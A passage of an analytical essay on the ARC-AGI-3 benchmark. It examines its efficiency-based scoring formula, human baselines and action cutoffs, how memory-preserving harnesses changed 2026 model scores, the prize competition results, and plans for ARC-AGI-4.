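The higher limit lets a player's good levels make up for a bad one. Under the old limit, some players beat the human baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still scored below 100%. For example, an agent that needs 20% more actions than people on the last of six levels, and clearly fewer on the rest, would have scored 91% under the old limit and scores 100% under the new one. The completion cap dates from the same day. It was unnecessary before, because an agent that cannot earn more than 100% on any level cannot score above its share of completed levels.

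*Witness* (2026), which adopts RHAE for its own puzzle games, notes that an efficient level can now offset an inefficient one but never an unsolved one. The formula is therefore more lenient than ARC Prize's description of 100% as beating every level at or above median human efficiency. If an agent scores 115% on each of the first five of six levels, it can use about 26% more actions than people on the last and still get 100% for the environment. A perfect score shows that an agent completed every level, but not that it was as efficient as people on each one.

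ARC Prize reports that the changes raised scores by only 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI. An increase that small is plausible for the AI systems of the time, which scored below 1%, but it is hard to explain for people. In the example with five players, the average level score rises from 56% to 91%. When only two or three people finish a level, the median player is also the second-best, so the baselines of the hardest levels did not change. But in most public environments, at least five people completed every level, so the standard there should have become noticeably easier to meet.

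ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) gives the same date for new versions of 15 public environments, so a public score from March may differ from a later one because both the rules and the games changed.

### Different failures, same score

momom2 objects that the formula penalises below-human play quadratically "for no reason" and gives the hardest levels the most weight, so that the score is informative only near human performance. The foundation did give a reason, but the criticism of the result is fair.

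Two agents can both score 4.8% in a six-level environment despite playing very differently. One completes the first level in as many actions as people need and then gets stuck. The other completes all six levels but needs about 4.6 times as many actions as people on each. The second agent has discovered every rule and the goal, while the first may have done little more than find its way around an introductory level.

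A low score therefore doesn't show whether an agent failed to complete levels or completed them but took many actions. This was the distinction researchers most needed when every leading model scored below 1%. The foundation would reply that it wants to measure how efficiently a system learns, and that an agent that needs nearly five times as much experience has learned inefficiently. That is reasonable for a single headline score, but also publishing the number of completed levels, which the foundation's recordings already contain, would remove most of the ambiguity.

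### What an average person scores

In July 2026, OpenAI used the foundation's records of play to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public environments.

The figure is low mainly because many people did not finish, and they mostly missed late levels, which have high weights. Someone who completes four of six levels exactly at the human baseline scores 10 ÷ 21, which is also 48%. People who finish can lose points too, since by definition some need more actions than the median.

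OpenAI published the estimate in its critique of the official harness, so it had an interest in a modest human score. It did not show its calculation. Still, the figure falls within momom2's rough range of 40% to 80%, and other researchers can check it against the public records.

A score of 100% represents a composite player who finishes every level and performs on each one like a typical person who completed it. By the human estimate, a model that scores 50% on the public set is about level with the average person who walked into the test centre, not half as good. The same may not hold for the hidden environments, which have no comparable human estimate.

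The human baseline is also less demanding than it could be. The prompt did not ask people or models to use fewer actions, and the bonus for each solved environment rewarded people more for speed than for using few actions. However, *ARC-AGI-3* mentions that some participants reset a level after finding the solution to redo it more efficiently, so a few did care about their action counts.

### Baselines that rest on two people

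momom2 also calls the human baseline noisy, because it is close to the best possible play in some environments and far from it in others. The problem is greatest where few people finished. If two people complete a level in 40 and 90 actions, the baseline is 90. Had a third person on the panel finished in 45, it would be 45, and an agent that used 90 actions would score 25% instead of 100%.

Late levels have the fewest finishers and the most weight. The last of bp35's nine levels had two finishers and makes up 20% of the environment score. Baseline errors of this kind partly cancel out over 55 hidden environments, and they matter little when comparing two models, because both face the same baselines. They matter more when claiming that a model has reached human efficiency in a particular environment.

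### The cutoff at five times the human baseline

In official tests, the foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. If the baseline is ten actions, the agent gets 50. The foundation needs this limit because a full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores "negligible", since an agent that needs more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% for the level anyway.

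This reasoning considers only the level where the agent stops. Agents have to complete the levels in order, so a cutoff on level 2 also takes away levels 3 to 6. Suppose an agent matches people on the first level, needs six times as many actions on the second, and would match people on the remaining four:

| | With the cutoff | Without the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 2 × 1/36 = 0.06 |
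| Levels 3 to 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Environment score | 1 ÷ 21 = 4.8% | 19.06 ÷ 21 = 90.7% |

The foundation has not published tests with and without the limit, which would show how often this happens. An agent that is completely lost, like Banwait's in vc33, will rarely recover. But an agent that discovers a rule late and then plays efficiently would lose a lot, and the foundation later observed that leading models tend to play efficiently once they understand an environment.

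Actions taken before a defeat also count toward the allowance, because the count continues after a reset. People instead had a limit of 30 minutes, so a person who pressed keys quickly could take more actions to explore than a model could and still complete the later levels.

### Did efficiency separate people from machines?

ARC Prize chose actions as the unit because it expected a lasting gap in how efficiently people and AI used them. It wrote in its 2025 review that action efficiency revealed "a clear divide" between the two. Before the launch, the foundation thought that even an AI system that solved an environment might need far more exploration than a person.

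The results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 refuted the prediction for the strongest models. ARC Prize found that Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort and with the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra beat the typical successful player.

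The foundation now describes leading models' behaviour as "binary-like". A model either fails to understand the mechanics or understands them and then plays about as efficiently as people. Only brute-force programs still fit the original expectation that machines would win levels but waste actions.

Banwait found a similar but less clear-cut pattern in a weaker agent on the public environments. The agent completed 143 of 183 levels. It matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those and earned the maximum score of 115% on 62%. On the median completed level, it used 77% as many actions as people. But it used more actions than people on about a third of the levels it completed, so understanding a level well enough to win did not always make it as efficient as people.

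Astra's advantage is measured against a baseline of median human players, and the foundation has not reported how Astra compares with the best ones. In the example with five players, someone who used half as many actions as the median would only have tied with the fastest person.

A model can also save actions by using computing power to work out moves in advance. Astra needed less experience than people, but its test run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 environments. The foundation paid people about $13 per environment they attempted, before bonuses.

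The formula gives little credit for a lead of this size. Using 51.7% fewer actions than people on a level gives a squared ratio of about 430%, but the level score is capped at 115%, and the completion cap then limits the score for a finished environment to 100%. A later model that halved Astra's action counts would score almost no higher. Researchers have begun to report other figures alongside RHAE for this reason. *VISTA* adds the total number of actions, to distinguish runs with the same score, and *Witness* adds an uncapped score and a comparison with the shortest possible solution.

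## AI results in 2026 and the effect of memory

The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Better models account for much of the rise, but models also scored higher once they could retain more information between actions. Since September, the ARC Prize Foundation has run leading models in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features from the model's provider.

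All scores below are from the semi-private set of 55 hidden environments. The foundation had a single official setup until September, and scores from that setup are listed here under the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* classifies them the same way.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
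| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | |
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

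The pairs of scores for October and November come from Faisal, except for Fable 5.2's 97.7%. ARC Prize lists that score on its *Results* page without naming the harness. It is almost certainly the Provider Adapter score, since Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness.

The record in the Standard harness rose fastest in the eight weeks between early July and early September, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Opus 5's score from this period may be low. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) mentions that the foundation had little time for testing and ran the model only at high reasoning effort, not at its maximum. Opus 5 still completed five public environments that no model had beaten before.

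Which model comes first also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by two with the Provider Adapter. The scores of the three October and November models span 31 points in the Standard harness but are within three points of each other with the adapter.

### Two versions of the launch scores

At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported a frontier AI score of 0.26%. The April version of the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists 0.50% for the best model "at release". The difference is most likely due to the scoring revision of 14 April, which changed the standard of comparison from the second-best human player to the median player.

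Raising the baseline raises old scores even though the agents have not played again. If the baseline for a level goes from 10 to 14 actions, a weak agent's score on that level nearly doubles, because the formula squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions. The foundation did not update the whole paper, and one passage in the April version still names the second-best player as the human baseline.

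A model with either score could barely play. An agent that completes only the first of six levels, as efficiently as a person, scores 4.8% for that environment. If it does this in six of the 55 environments and completes no levels in the rest, its total score is about 0.5%.

### OpenAI's experiment with memory

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was hard to reconcile with its other results. The model scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and according to OpenAI it had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the ARC-AGI-3 score "scandalous". OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the official setup, which kept the model's short replies but deleted its private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded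 175,000 characters.

Suppose a model works out on turn 20 that a door opens only while a block rests on a certain square, and replies with just the next action. On turn 21, it can see the moves that led to this conclusion but not the conclusion itself. It has to work out the rule again and may get it wrong. By about turn 60, it can no longer see the frames that supported the rule either.

OpenAI ran Sol through its Responses API, an interface that can keep a model's reasoning from one turn to the next. Instead of deleting old messages, OpenAI used compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary. Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (units of text). It no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn, so it reasoned less before each action. With the new settings, Sol completed all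 six levels of a public environment in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

The experiment changed two settings, and OpenAI gives a score only for the combination, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in the result and could test only on the public set. But the foundation later ran tests on hidden environments and found a large effect in the same direction.

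Sol could still improve after it was given better memory. In the Schema harness, which has the model write and test a simulator of each environment, it scored 95.35% on the public set. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran Sol with more reasoning on any environment where it had scored below 80% and kept the better result, as they report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

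### One interface for all, or each model as its users know it

When OpenAI published these results, the foundation replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with less visible choices about settings, prompts and software. The company recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex also keep it. A harness that deletes this reasoning puts the model in a situation it was not trained for.

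The same interface can also affect models unequally. When the harness deletes all reasoning outside the visible replies, a model that does most of its thinking in those replies loses little, but one that thinks in private loses a great deal. The Decoder raises the related question of whether the foundation tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, part of Opus 5's 22-point lead came from the interface rather than the model.

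OpenAI's experiment does not show that Sol was the better player, because the two models' scores come from different sets of environments. Sol scored 38.3% on the public set, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private set. In the official setup, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so even with better memory it could still have scored below Opus 5 on the semi-private set.

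Chollet responded that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge about its format, are still not allowed. General API settings are allowed if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as the foundation clearly reports the settings and the cost.

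Under this rule, the origin of a feature matters more than how much it helps. Compaction is allowed because OpenAI built it for long conversations of any kind. The searchable log from Duke University is arguably just as general, but its developers built it while working on ARC-AGI-3. If OpenAI offered a similar log to all its customers, the rule would presumably allow it, even if it did the same thing for the player. The rule is still useful because it excludes strategies written for these games, which reflect the ability of their human authors more than that of the model.

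In September, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result and label them. Standard harness results compare models under the same minimal conditions, and Provider Adapter results show how well each model plays with its company's own memory features. The foundation also began calling even its minimal setup a harness, as its critics had done from the beginning, although the technical paper had said the official leaderboard would use no harness.

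Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. TNW criticised the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses, and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column without mentioning the harness, which makes the same mistake easy. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, still an eightfold increase.

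### GPT-6 Astra with and without the adapter

The foundation tested Astra on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The costs are rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
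| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference to the scores. All six are within 3.2 points of one another, and a single environment accounts for 1.8 points, so their order may be due to chance.

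In the Standard harness, reasoning effort made a difference of up to 45 points, but the worst result came from low effort rather than none. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its replies, which the harness keeps, while at low effort some of that thinking moves into hidden reasoning, which the harness deletes.

The bottom row also makes it doubtful that hidden reasoning is the main thing the adapter preserves. The score there rises from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. If Astra produces no hidden reasoning at this setting, most of that gain would have to come from how the adapter handles earlier frames and replies. A run with only one of the two memory features would settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the foundation reports one.

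Astra needed the adapter to raise its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the adapter would not have raised Sol's score that high. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, on public environments that had been easier for it than the hidden ones. TNW's headline therefore goes too far in concluding that the record came from a harness and not from the model, although TNW emphasises that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

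Better memory also made the test cheaper and faster. Astra solved 167 combinations of environment and effort level in both harnesses, and on these the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took little more than a quarter of the time. Maximum reasoning effort also cost less than no reasoning in both harnesses, probably because a model that thinks longer takes fewer actions, and every action requires another request to the company's servers.

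### Whether memory is part of the test

The foundation argues that the Standard harness gives a model everything it needs to solve an environment and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes that a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. Deciding what to keep is a skill, because a note like "the door is open" will soon be out of date, while "the door opens when the block is on the square" is useful on every later level.

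The foundation has also counted memory among the abilities it tests, though not consistently. The technical paper omits it, but Faisal reports that the foundation named it again in the December 2026 results, alongside goal acquisition, planning and exploration.

The best argument for the Provider Adapter comes from the human tests. People had no notepad, but after pressing a key to test an idea, they still remembered the idea when the frame changed. To match the Standard harness, a player would have to forget everything after every move and rely on written notes, and the foundation never tested people that way. The Provider Adapter puts a model in conditions closer to those of the people who set the human baseline.

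The Standard harness gives the model less memory than a person has, but the adapter may give it more. A model can consult an exact grid of 4,096 numbers from many turns ago as long as the grid remains in its history, and no person can remember a picture that precisely.

A model also has to treat its notes as the only record it will have. The original prompt said that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but not that everything else would be lost. The foundation noticed this problem before OpenAI's experiment. In the spring, it reworded the default prompt to explicitly invite models to include context for later turns, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol scored 7.8% after this change, so a clearer prompt was not enough.

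A high score in the Standard harness is therefore easier to interpret than a low one. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can learn most of the environments and also keep good notes about them. Sol's 7.8% could have come from poor learning or poor notes, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that it came from both. The Provider Adapter is a better test of how efficiently a system learns, because a system that loses its conclusions after each step has little chance to show what it could have learned. The Standard harness is better for comparing how well models condense what they know.

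### The prize competition

Teams in the 2026 competition could build any harness they liked, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rules out internet access during the evaluation, so entries could not use models such as Astra. The winners also had to publish their code. The final scores come from the fully private set.

Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56% in the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-2 competition. The two competitions together attracted 8,466 teams. No one won the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, and it carries over to the next annual competition.

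Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with The Duck. ARC Prize described how the leading entries worked at that stage, and the final versions may differ. The Duck ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run on the competition's hardware. The model could choose to view the board as an image, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that zooms in on a region. It then wrote Python code to analyse the board and choose an action.

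Reki, in second place, and forge, in third, used the open model Gemma-4-31B and a simpler method. The model looked at pictures of recent frames and replied with its next action. Reki's could plan up to four actions at a time. These entries, and the research paper that won first place in the competition's paper track, dealt with memory in different ways:

| System | What the model can draw on later |
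|---|---|
| The Duck | Its instructions and recent messages; the oldest messages drop out |
| Reki | Recent frames and a set of reflections that it updates about every ten steps |
| forge | Recent frames and a similar set of reflections |
| The paper by Fox and colleagues | A complete history, which the model searches with code |

The Duck discards old messages much as the official setup did in July. But it works in a live Python session, where variables normally persist between steps, so the model can presumably store a fact there before the message containing it disappears.

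Complex software built around the model did not help these teams much. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with tools the lab had designed by hand than with tools the model improvised. The lab attributed its progress to better models and the use of images. The forge system can propose several actions and score them against one another, but its best run had all of this switched off.

Tufa Labs' final score is slightly higher than the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra reached in the Standard harness. However, the two systems played different environments, and Tufa Labs had months to prepare for this kind of game, while the Standard harness includes no such preparation. The scores are therefore not evidence that a small open model had caught up. Tufa Labs' result shows how much a team can achieve on modest hardware when it can choose its own software.

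### What the rise means for the design

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in a little over five months, if one accepts the Provider Adapter result, whereas ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years. Before scores rose that high, ARC-AGI-3 still tested something that the static puzzles did not. In July, Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public environments, even with its memory settings switched on, so the harness alone does not explain the gap.

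The games also still separate models below the top. The *Results* page lists these scores from the autumn:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |

The last column reverses the order of the middle one, so skill at the static puzzles does not simply transfer to the environments. The harness, which is not named on the page, may again have contributed to some of the low scores.

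According to the technical paper, an AI system beats the benchmark when it matches human action efficiency, averaged over private environments it has never seen. Astra met this standard on the semi-private set with the Provider Adapter, but no model has met it in the Standard harness.

The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It says it made clear at the launch, before models had succeeded, that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The position also follows from its definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can. A system must be able to learn these games to meet that definition, but learning them demonstrates the ability for only one narrow family of skills.

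One of two limits that ARC Prize concedes is that the environments are deterministic, which makes learning from a mistake much easier. If a player expects a door to open and it stays shut, something in the player's theory is wrong. If doors also jammed at random one time in ten, a single failure would prove little, and the player would need three in a row before the chance of getting them under a correct theory fell to 1 in 1,000. An agent that revises its rules after every failed prediction, as some of the best ones do, would often discard a correct rule.

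The environments are also closed-ended. A designer chose each level's win condition in advance, and the software signals when the player has met it. Scientists and engineers, by contrast, often have to decide which problem is worth solving and when a solution is good enough.

In an account of the December results, Faisal connects this limit with the year's advances in mathematics. The foundation pointed to OpenAI's proof on the forced Navier–Stokes equations and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In its view, both proofs show the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. It concluded that leading AI systems can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally.

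ARC-AGI-4, which the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release in the first quarter of 2027, is meant to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. The foundation calls this difference the "invention gap". In September, it had said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

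Scoring will be harder than in ARC-AGI-3, where software can check whether a player has reached a winning state and count the actions. A designer cannot write a win condition for an invention beforehand without already knowing what the invention should achieve. The foundation would also have to establish that an idea is new to the system that produced it, but it cannot inspect the training data of the models it tests.
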